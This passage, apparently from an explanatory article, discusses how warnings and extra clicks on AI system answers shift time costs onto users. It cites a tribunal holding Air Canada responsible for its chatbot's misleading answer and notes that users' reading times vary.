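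An organisation can avoid some of this work by improving its system. If users still accepted half of the wrong answers, reducing errors from 50 to 40 per 1,000 answers would mean they accepted five fewer. The invented design has the same benefit but takes 8.3 hours of users' time. Adding a warning or an extra click is still usually cheaper for the organisation than improving the system, because users spend the extra time.

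A warning doesn't necessarily transfer legal responsibility. Blanchard's team cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

The extra time probably varies a lot between users. An explanation that one person reads in thirty seconds could take a minute for someone who has a reading difficulty or is working in a second language. The studies by Swaroop, Buçinca and Collins recruited mainly or only English speakers in the United States, so their average times are little help in estimating how long these users would need.
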